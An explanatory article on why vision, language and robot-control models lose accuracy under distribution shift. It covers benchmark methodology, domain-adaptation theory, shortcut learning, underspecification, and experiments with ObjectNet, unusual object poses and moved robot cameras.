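# Brittleness of deployed vision and language systems outside controlled conditions, and what it means for safe use

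## What brittleness means and how these systems are tested

Brittleness, in machine learning, is a sharp loss of performance when a system's inputs change in ways that should not change the right answer. It affects programs that classify photographs, answer questions in text and steer robots, and it matters most when people use these programs outside the conditions in which developers tested them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated robot arm on tabletop tasks such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. The policy, the program that turns what the robot sees into movements, succeeded in 95.3% of trials with the camera in its usual place, but in only 16.8% after the researchers moved the camera.

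Some of the camera moves were large. The researchers placed the camera up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene within a cone of up to 75 degrees, and this policy had no wrist camera to provide a second view. But the bowl, the plate and the instruction stayed the same, and a person steering the arm over a video link would have seen the bowl and known where to put it.

Calling a system "brittle" implies that it performs well within some limits and fails just outside them. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, disputes both claims. In Lohn's experiments, accuracy declined smoothly as inputs moved away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans. Even on familiar inputs, the most celebrated systems of the time made far too many errors for safety-critical work. Whether accuracy drops sharply therefore has to be measured separately for each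 system and each kind of change.

### How the models learn

All the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They learn through training rather than following rules written by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its outputs improve.

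Image classifiers are trained on labelled photographs. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual method with ImageNet, a labelled collection that commonly supplies 1,000 categories. The network assigns a probability to every category, and training reduces −log p(y | I), where I is the image and y its correct label. This quantity is close to zero when the probability of the correct label is near 1, and grows large as that probability approaches zero.

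A language model is trained on text and answers in text. It first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and this training raises the probability it assigns to text that people wrote. Developers then refine the model on examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. Many VLMs cut the image into small squares, convert each square into a list of numbers, and feed those lists to a language model along with the question.

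A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build one by training a VLM further on recorded demonstrations, in which a human operator guides a robot through a task. Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Foundry*, built one from scratch. They first trained a language model of 1.2 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text, then extended it to handle images, and finally added a module that outputs actions. They also point out that robot data is scarcer than text and images and, above all, less varied. A VLA's training data may include text and pictures of many kitchens but demonstrations of movement in only a few. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect test scores fail after small changes to the scene.

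### Why the standard test resembles the training data

A standard test measures a model on held-out examples that developers gathered in the same way as the training data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace its spread to DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had funded grand promises about machine vision and translation but could not tell whether anyone was making progress, so in the late 1980s it began to publish data for narrowly defined problems and to score competitors on examples they had not seen. Public tests like these, with a fixed dataset and scoring method, are called benchmarks.

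The error rate on the test examples estimates the error rate on all examples of the same kind, including those nobody has collected. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is good if the test examples played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from one unchanging source, and are numerous enough. Even then, the estimate is trustworthy only for examples from that source.

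A test set could in principle come from the place where someone means to use the system, but Lohn observes that it is almost always a random sample of the same collection that supplied the training set. Labelling images and recording demonstrations is expensive, and it is easier to gather one large set and divide it than to gather two.

A random split hides a model's reliance on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so do the cows in the test photographs, and a model that has learned to detect grass scores well. Vo describes a real example from tests in which a model answers questions about a picture. Questions beginning "Do you see a ..." had the answer "yes" so often that a model could do well on them without using the picture. A later version added pairs of pictures for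 which the same question has different answers, which weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for models trained on much of the web. The training data may contain test questions or near copies of them, so a model can score well from memory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a model looks robust merely because the benchmark resembles its training data, but still fails when users' goals or ways of interacting with it change.

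### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The usual notation writes x for an input, y for its right answer, and p(x, y) for how often the two occur together. That joint frequency factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classifies shifts by which factor changes.

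In covariate shift, the inputs change, so p(x) differs, but the relation between input and answer, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian, but the contrast and brightness are new. For language models, the inputs change whenever the users do. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained language models on real requests from one period, user group or place and tested them on requests from another. Another language model compared their answers with those of models trained on requests that matched the test. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This figure measures how often their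 answers were judged worse, not how much worse they were or how far accuracy fell.

Label shift is a change in the mix of answers, p(y), while each kind of item looks the same as before. A program trained to recognise hair colour in photographs from Italy will be given more photographs of blond people in Norway, though blond hair looks the same in both countries. Similarly, a spam filter might be moved from a mailbox where 10% of messages are spam to one where 50% are. If it catches 80% of spam and correctly passes 99% of other messages in both mailboxes, its overall accuracy falls from 97.1% to 89.5%, so a drop in overall accuracy does not by itself prove that a system is brittle.

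With concept shift, the relation p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. In the survey's language example, a model trained before 2023 is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. It may well name Paris Saint-Germain, although the right answer has become Inter Miami. Similarly, if the people who define an image classifier's categories merge two of them, an unchanged photograph needs a new label. These models are out of date, which is a different problem from brittleness and needs a different fix. In practice, the two problems are often hard to separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists among the shifts that language models face both new dialects, which don't change the right answer, and new laws, which may.

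Brittleness, then, is mostly a matter of covariate shift. Even there, a test has to rule out other explanations for a poor score.

### Telling brittleness from other kinds of failure

A robot that succeeds in 17% of trials wherever the camera stands is bad at the task rather than brittle. The same distinction applies to language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. But a low score on a physics exam in one of those languages does not show whether the model struggles with the language or the physics. To find out, an examiner has to give the model the same questions in English.

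A paired test presents each item with and without one change. Because both scores come from the same items, hard items lower both equally, and the difference between the scores is due to the change. The usual measure is the accuracy drop, which is the score on unchanged inputs minus the score on changed inputs, in percentage points. For the robot with the moved camera, the drop is 95.3 − 16.8 = 78.5 points.

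The method depends on the change not affecting the right answer, and careful researchers check this. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the spelling, spacing and phrasing of standard exam questions for language models. A language model reviewed samples of the altered questions, and three human experts reviewed samples of the riskiest alterations. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all the information needed to answer it.

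The accuracy drop is also a net figure, so it can hide many changed answers. If a typing error turns ten correct answers in a hundred into wrong ones and eight wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy drops by only two points even though eighteen answers have changed. Romanou and colleagues therefore record whether each answer is right or wrong and split the variance of those results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being consistently harder than others. The other comes from the same question being answered correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. They measure brittleness as this second part's share of the total variance.

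Some of that second part may be due to chance. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a robot's grip can slip on one attempt and hold on the next. If a robot that succeeds 80% of the time is tested twice, with 50 trials each time and nothing changed, the two success rates will differ by eight points or more over a third of the time. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of wording from chance, so their figure is an upper limit on that effect. Researchers can address this problem by repeating trials and using suitable statistics. Mercat and colleagues compare robot policies over repeated trials with a test that allows researchers to stop early or add trials as results come in, which produces false findings with ordinary tests. Chance could plausibly explain a drop of a few points,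 but not one of 78 points.

Deliberate attacks are a separate subject. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to mislead a model, often by searching through tiny permitted changes for the one that causes the largest error in that model. A successful attack proves that such an input exists, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary use will produce one, because fog, knocked cameras and typing errors don't target the model's weaknesses.

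### Average and worst-case results

Researchers must decide how to combine results from different kinds of natural change. Fei and colleagues made seven kinds of change to their robot's task. The policy with the 78-point drop still succeeded in 92.5% of trials when they altered the background textures, and it averaged about 60% over all seven changes. That average would predict performance in use only if the seven changes were as common there as in the test, which is unlikely. The 92.5% figure is more relevant to a factory that bolts its cameras down and repaints its walls, while the 16.8% figure is more relevant to one where staff keep moving the cameras.

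A worst-case result is the lowest score across the changes tested. Romanou and colleagues report something close to this, the largest drop within each group of related changes. Worst-case results suit situations where one bad condition is enough to cause harm. However, testing more kinds of change can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, so studies that test different numbers of changes are hard to compare. The largest of several uncertain drops is also likely to be partly due to chance.

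Deployers can also limit the conditions a system will face. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as place, weather and type of user, in which a system is meant to work. Lohn's example is a driverless car that operates only in sunny, dry regions and so never has to drive in snow.

### From a test score to a decision

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of pre-deployment results to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. Benchmark scores can still help in comparing systems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that rankings of image models carry over well from one dataset to another, even to one that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, although the accuracy figures do not. This suggests that a benchmark is more useful for choosing between two image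 classifiers than for estimating how often the chosen one will fail. However, rankings can also change. Among the language models that Romanou and colleagues tested, a single kind of alteration changed the relative order in 63% of cases.

A hospital, carmaker or warehouse considering one of these systems has a test score from one set of conditions and plans to use the system in another. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any conclusion reaching beyond the source of the test data needs further assumptions, which someone has to state and support with evidence.

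## What theory says about unfamiliar inputs

When a model's inputs come from the same source as the test examples, a result in probability called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the error measured on a standard test is likely to be from the true one. For m independent test examples and any margin t,

Pr(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

With 10,000 test photographs and a margin of two percentage points (t = 0.02), the right-hand side is about 0.0007, so the measured error is almost certainly within two points of the true error, regardless of how the model works.

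The "true error" in this formula is the model's average error on examples from the same source as the test examples. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality no longer holds when the model's inputs come from a different source. Testing on more daytime photographs only makes the estimate of the daytime error rate more precise.

### When the worse model scores higher

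*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) repeats a classic example of an unfamiliar input: a cow on a sandy beach, or a camel in a green pasture, when the training photographs rarely show either. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the photographs show cows and half camels, and the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the label in 95% of the training photographs. Suppose also that the animal's shape, as far as a network can make it out, gives the right answer 90% of the time on any background.

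Suppose one model tells two animals apart by background and scores 95% on the standard test, while another uses shape and scores 90%. A developer who relies on that test will choose the background model. But where either animal can appear on either background at random, the background model's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing, while the shape model still scores 90%.

Using both cues does not help. If the two cues go wrong independently, the background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5% of training photographs (0.95 × 0.10), while the reverse happens in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). The background is therefore more likely to be right when the cues conflict, so the most accurate rule on the standard test is to always follow the background. Training favors the same rule because training reduces errors on photographs of the same kind. A larger test set from the same source would only make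 the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

How much this matters depends on where the model is used. The background model remains better as long as backgrounds agree with the label more than 90% of the time, which may be true on another farm but is unlikely in a zoo.

### A bound on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how large the error in a new place can be. They call the origin of the training data the source and the place of use the target. For problems with two possible answers, they proved that every model h in a given family (for example, all the networks that one design allows) satisfies

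target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ

A standard test estimates the source error. The second term uses the divergence, d, between source and target inputs. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the sum of source and target error for the best joint model, which is the model in the family with the smallest such sum. If λ is large, no model in the family does well on both source and target inputs, and training on source data alone is unlikely to produce a good target model.

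The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. On target inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two models disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the models' disagreement rate on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most half the divergence. The models can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

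If a family contains only the two animal models, the best joint model is the one that follows shape. Its error is 10% on both source and target, so λ is 20%. The two models disagree on 14% of the training photographs and on 50% of those with random backgrounds, a gap of 36 points. For the background model, the bound is 5 + 36 + 20 = 61%, and the target error is 50%. For the shape model, the bound is 10 + 36 + 20 = 66%, and the target error is 10%. The bound holds for both models, but choosing the model with the lower bound would mean choosing the background model, which has the higher target error. This happens because the divergence and λ are the same for every model in the family, so ranking models by the bound is the same as ranking them by source error.

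The two new terms are also hard to measure. Calculating the divergence exactly requires searching every pair of models in the family, and adding models can widen the largest gap but never narrow it. Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two sets are. This method needs no labels, but it may underestimate the divergence, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. Computing such a bound is intractable even for simple linear classifiers.

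Measuring λ requires labelled examples from the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of these to estimate λ well would not need to rely on a model trained elsewhere. They did not measure λ in their own experiments, which classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They reasonably assumed it was negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware.

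Neither term can be left out. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, describe a case in which the divergence is tiny and a model still fails almost completely. Closely spaced points along a line are numbered in order. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, which all have the right answer 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, which all have the right answer 1. No point changes its answer, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. The divergence is tiny because models that each cut the line at one place can barely separate the two sets. Yet the model that is perfect on the odd points is wrong on almost all the even ones, and λ is close to 1. Real photographs are rarely arranged like this, but a developer could not detect such a case from the unlabelled inputs.

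### Reweighting, and where it fails

A developer who knows how the place of use differs from the training data can sometimes correct for the difference. The usual method gives each example a weight equal to the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training:

w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_training(x)

In the animal example, 5% of the training photographs show an animal on the "wrong" background, compared with 50% in deployment. Each photograph with a wrong background therefore gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each of the others gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. With these weights, the background model scores 50% on the original test photographs and the shape model scores 90%, the same as in deployment. The weights can also be used in training.

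The method requires that every kind of input that occurs in deployment also occur in the training data, a condition that *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states formally. If every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, the ratio for a cow on a beach has zero in its denominator. Reweighting the existing photographs cannot make up for the missing one. If a developer overlooked the gap and reweighted them anyway, the background model would score 100% on them.

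Weighted error estimates become imprecise when relevant test cases are rare, well before they are absent. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 test photographs show a mismatched background, while half of all deployment inputs do. Each of those ten photographs gets a weight of 50, so a single mistake on one of them moves the estimated error by five percentage points. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this loss of precision. Here it is about 40, which means the 1,000 labelled photographs give roughly the same precision as 40 equally weighted ones.

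One compromise is to raise the ratio to a power between zero and one, which pulls all the weights towards one. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), this steadies the estimate but corrects less of the shift, and the best power depends on facts the developer does not know, such as the severity of the shift. The ratio itself is usually unknown too. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much of the existing work assumes the ratio either never exceeds some limit or is known exactly. The animal example was simpler because it reduced each photograph to one known fact, whether its background matched. A real photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of reweighted estimates may rise sharply with the number of input features.

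### Shortcut learning

Reweighting by background also requires someone to suspect that the background matters, and often nobody does until the model fails. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many seemingly unrelated failures come from learning shortcuts. They sort the rules a network might learn into nested groups. Some rules fit the training examples, and some of those also work on a standard test. A few of the rules that pass the test also work on systematically different data, including the rule the developer intended. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the standard test but fail on the different data.

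Their demonstration uses small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position and not by shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures with the original arrangement could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

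Similar cases occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token in the scans, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. They also discuss BERT, an early language model, which picked the correct line of argument more often than chance in one dataset by relying on cues such as the word "not". When researchers removed such cues, its performance fell to chance.

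Part of the explanation is that once one cue predicts the labels well, the usual training objective, −log p for the correct label, is already low, so there is little pressure to learn a second cue. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used the position of the stars and moons.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, more data of the same kind rarely helps, because the misleading pattern is often real. Grazing cows usually stand on grass, so a million more photographs of cows will mostly show the same thing. Changing the data to break a particular pattern can work, but only if someone has noticed the pattern. Their argument concerns what a network can learn from such data, and experiments are needed to determine how much a change of background lowers a given model's accuracy.

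### Underspecification

With the cows and camels, choosing by test score led to the wrong model because the background model was more accurate on the standard test. The three rules for the stars and moons are equally good on the standard test, so the score gives no reason to choose any of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this second situation underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Which one the developer gets then depends on arbitrary details.

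Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1, so both fit the first weeks perfectly. But at the peak, the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second about 1.5%.

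To look for the same thing in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the network's starting weights. Their accuracy on the standard test was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The researchers then ran stress tests using altered or unusual photographs. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies that did slightly better on the standard test did not reliably do better on the stress tests.

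Averages hide some of the divergence. Two of these networks gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Some of that increase comes from ObjectNet's choice of objects, because the two networks already gave different answers on about 25% of ImageNet images of the same kinds of object.

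The team found the same pattern in systems closer to practical use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more from one another on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, but the team calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For language, they trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them did about equally well on the standard test. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between the answers and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others.

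In the ImageNet experiment, all 50 networks lost about 56 points on pixelated images, and the choice of seed changed the result by only a few points either way. On ObjectNet, their accuracy averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Underspecification therefore explains why networks with equally good test scores can behave differently, but it does not explain most of the drop, which all the networks shared. Changing the seed is a small variation, though, and changing the design or training method might produce models that differ much more. Because the seed still made some difference, developers cannot assume that stress test results for one trained network apply to the next, even when the code and data are identical.

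### How loose the bounds are

None of this mathematics predicts the size of a real accuracy drop. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had calculated the value of its whole bound. They then calculated four bounds on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They deliberately made the conditions easy by including every kind of target input in the training data and treating the reweighting ratios as known exactly. All four bounds were still above 100% error, so they did not rule out any possible error rate.

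Much of the looseness had little to do with the shift. It came from a penalty for how far training moves the network's weights from their starting point, which is a long way. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced the penalty by training briefly on part of the data, treating the result as the new starting point, and calculating the bound on the remaining data. Some of the bounds then fell to useful levels. The tightest bound that needed no target labels was a version of reweighting, so it fails, as reweighting does, on inputs that the training data lack.

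Ben-David and colleagues did not claim numerical accuracy either. In their experiments on product reviews, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was by itself well above one half, which already allows for a model worse than guessing. But training on more distant product categories did lead to higher error, as the theory predicts. A developer could reasonably use such a distance to decide which new site to test first, but not as a reason to skip testing.

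Theory gives firmer results about what a developer cannot know without further evidence. Redko and colleagues report a theorem by Ben-David and Urner about a target whose inputs all have the same right answer, which a single labelled target example would reveal. The learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and the two sets of inputs are similar. Even for black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, no method can guarantee an error below 10% with 90% confidence in every such case unless it has more than 800 trillion examples. The theorem concerns the worst case, and real images are far more regular, but relying on that regularity is an assumption that a score on source data cannot confirm. Under the theory, models with higher standard scores could still usually do better on shifted data too, but whether they do is an empirical question.

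Knowing how the data arose can support such an assumption. Groh argues that distribution shift is only a symptom of changes in how people create, collect and curate data, and recommends asking who appears in a dataset and when and where it was collected. Labelled examples from the setting where the system will be used are more direct evidence, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to them in full. Ben-David and colleagues calculated that, for a review classifier with 1,600 word features, it is best to train without the original data once there are more than about 3,130 labelled examples from the new setting, however much original data there is.

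## Experiments that change the camera angle or the object's pose

Photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, to find out how far image classifiers depend on such regularities. A phone app randomly assigned the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), the object's rotation and the camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). It showed the required position with an animated box rather than an example photograph, which might have led workers to choose typical-looking objects. The workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000 after checking them.

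The collection covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, six leading classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs. Newer classifiers did better on both collections, but the gap did not close. In a preliminary check, seven people named the objects in the photographs correctly about 95% of the time.

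### What caused the drop on ObjectNet

The difference of 40 to 45 points comes from an unpaired comparison of two collections of photographs, which differ in more than background, rotation and viewpoint. Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these three causes. For each kind of object, they ranked the four rooms from a classifier's best to its worst, then averaged the scores at each rank over all kinds of object. The top and bottom ranks differed by about 15 points. The same procedure gave 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

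However, ranking rooms by score produces a gap between the best and worst even if the room makes no difference. Each kind of object has roughly 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If a classifier had a 29% chance of recognising the object in each photograph, matching the network's overall accuracy in this analysis, its accuracy in the best room would exceed that in the worst by about 15 percentage points on average, by chance alone. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence about how much each of the three changes contributed.

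*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) noted that most ImageNet photographs show one object, often close up, whereas ObjectNet scenes usually contain several. A classifier might therefore fail because it responds to the wrong object. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 photographs and gave the classifiers only what was inside it. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published, and 20 to 30 points higher than when Borji ran the full photographs through the same code. For bananas, one of the easiest categories, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

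Difficulty locating the object thus accounts for at least a quarter of the reported drop, and perhaps for half or more if the larger gain carries over to the original code. Borji still found a large gap after cropping. The scores on full photographs are closer to what a user would experience, because nobody marks the object's location in a real kitchen. The scores on cropped photographs are better evidence about whether a classifier can recognise an object from an odd angle.

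On this test, the gap has since almost disappeared. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scored 88.2% on the 113 shared categories and 85.4% on ImageNet. It was trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images, then more briefly on video. Smaller models score nearly as well. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 79.2% for one image model and 80.6% for a rival with more than ten times as many weights. The comparison with ImageNet makes the new models look somewhat better than they are, because choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include five kinds of turtle, is harder than choosing among 113. The largest *Perception Encoder* model scored 79.0% when choosing among all 313 ObjectNet categories.

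Training sets of this size may also contain test photographs. Barbu and colleagues foresaw this and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that developers could search their data for copies.

### Objects in unusual poses

With computer graphics, researchers can show the same object against the same background and change only its orientation. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 17 objects, including a fire engine, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, and turned each one through a full circle about three axes. They chose objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time when they were within ten degrees of upright. All 38 networks tested did worse on the other orientations. Their accuracy fell by between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points, with an average drop of 29.5, and was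 lowest when the object was about 90 degrees from upright.

A version of EfficientNet, an image classifier, trained using 300 million images had the smallest drop. It made some errors that a person would also make, such as confusing the hammerhead with another shark when its head was out of sight, and some that a person would not, such as labelling a tank rotated 90 degrees as a shield.

Combining changes made matters worse. When Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes and also altered their size, the drops ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

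P(correct when turned and resized) ≈ P(correct when turned) × P(correct when resized)

A network that is right 80% of the time under each of two changes alone would be right about 64% of the time under both together. Tests that make one change at a time can therefore understate how difficult a place is when several things differ at once.

Accuracy fell less on real images than on rendered ones. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy on these frames averaged 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on both. People who film a bench seldom capture it from below or upside down, so the videos probably contain few of the views that caused the most errors. The 5.2-point drop is therefore the better guide for an app that identifies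 whatever a user points a phone at, while the results on rendered images are more relevant to a system that has to recognise an overturned lorry.

### Comparing models with people

Some poses are hard for people too, so a drop in a model's accuracy is more informative when people don't show the same drop. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on 147 rendered images of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated. For each image, they chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%. Some people could look for as long as they liked. In other trials, the image appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed immediately by flickering noise that interrupts further visual processing.

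| Viewer | Upright (%) | Turned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With unlimited time, in practice about two seconds, people recognized turned objects as well as upright ones. When they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the classifiers. Any claim that a model matches human vision therefore depends on how long people were allowed to look. Ollikka and colleagues note that an earlier study, which found networks close to people on distorted photographs, showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds.

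Even when people and the classifiers had similar scores, they made different mistakes. The classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised it from its overall shape in 40 milliseconds. People had trouble with a jellyfish that the classifiers recognised, possibly from the fine pattern on its body.

The choice of images put the classifiers at a disadvantage. EfficientNet had misclassified nearly half of the turned images, and its wrong guess served as the second option. Ollikka and colleagues left EfficientNet out of the comparison, but similar networks tend to make similar mistakes. On the turned images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80.0% and people scored nearly 100%. About 20 points is therefore a fairer estimate of the gap than the 32 in the table.

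Of the VLMs, only Google's Gemini 1.5 remained accurate, with 97.7% for the Flash version and 96.6% for Pro. The reason is unclear. A VLM receives both names along with the image and might use them to reinterpret the picture, as a person can, but the other VLMs received both names too. Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that Gemini's training data may have differed. Gemini's results contradict any general claim that neural networks cannot recognise objects in odd poses.

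### Searching for the worst small camera movement

Average accuracy over many views does not measure whether a correct answer would change if the camera moved slightly. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* with about half a million rendered images in 11 categories. They spread the camera positions and lighting evenly over the whole range, and gave every category the same plain material and background so the network could not use either as a shortcut. The test images came from the same range, so there was no distribution shift. Even so, a standard network recognised only 75% of new views of the objects in its training set.

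The team then searched for small camera changes that would make the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Ten numbers described the camera, including its position, its tilt and the point it faced. Starting from a correctly classified image, a program tried small random changes to these numbers and kept the ones that most reduced the network's confidence in the right answer. It then tried new changes close to those, and stopped when it found an error or after 15 rounds. In over 71% of cases, it found an error after changing the camera settings by less than 3.6%.

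Because a quarter of all views produce an error, ten views chosen independently at random would include at least one error about 94% of the time. The search's new finding is that the errors lie very close to correct answers. Madan and colleagues also found the errors spread fairly evenly over camera positions and angles, so an operator could not avoid them by ruling out certain views, as one might rule out upside-down pictures for people.

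Like a successful adversarial attack, the 71% figure is weak evidence of how often a knocked camera would cause an error, although a real camera could take every image the search finds. The result is more worrying for a moving camera if a single wrong label is enough to trigger an action, because the camera passes through many neighbouring views in a few seconds. Comparing the system's answers over several frames might correct some of these errors.

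### Robots whose cameras move

For a robot, one bad prediction can lead to others, because each movement changes what its cameras see next. Fei and colleagues tested ten policies in their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, including the one whose success rate fell from 95.3% to 16.8% when they moved its camera. They changed one thing at a time: the layout of the objects, the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, or the amount of image noise. The table gives success rates for some of the policies.

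| Policy | No change (%) | Camera moved (%) | Arm starts elsewhere (%) | Instruction reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 |

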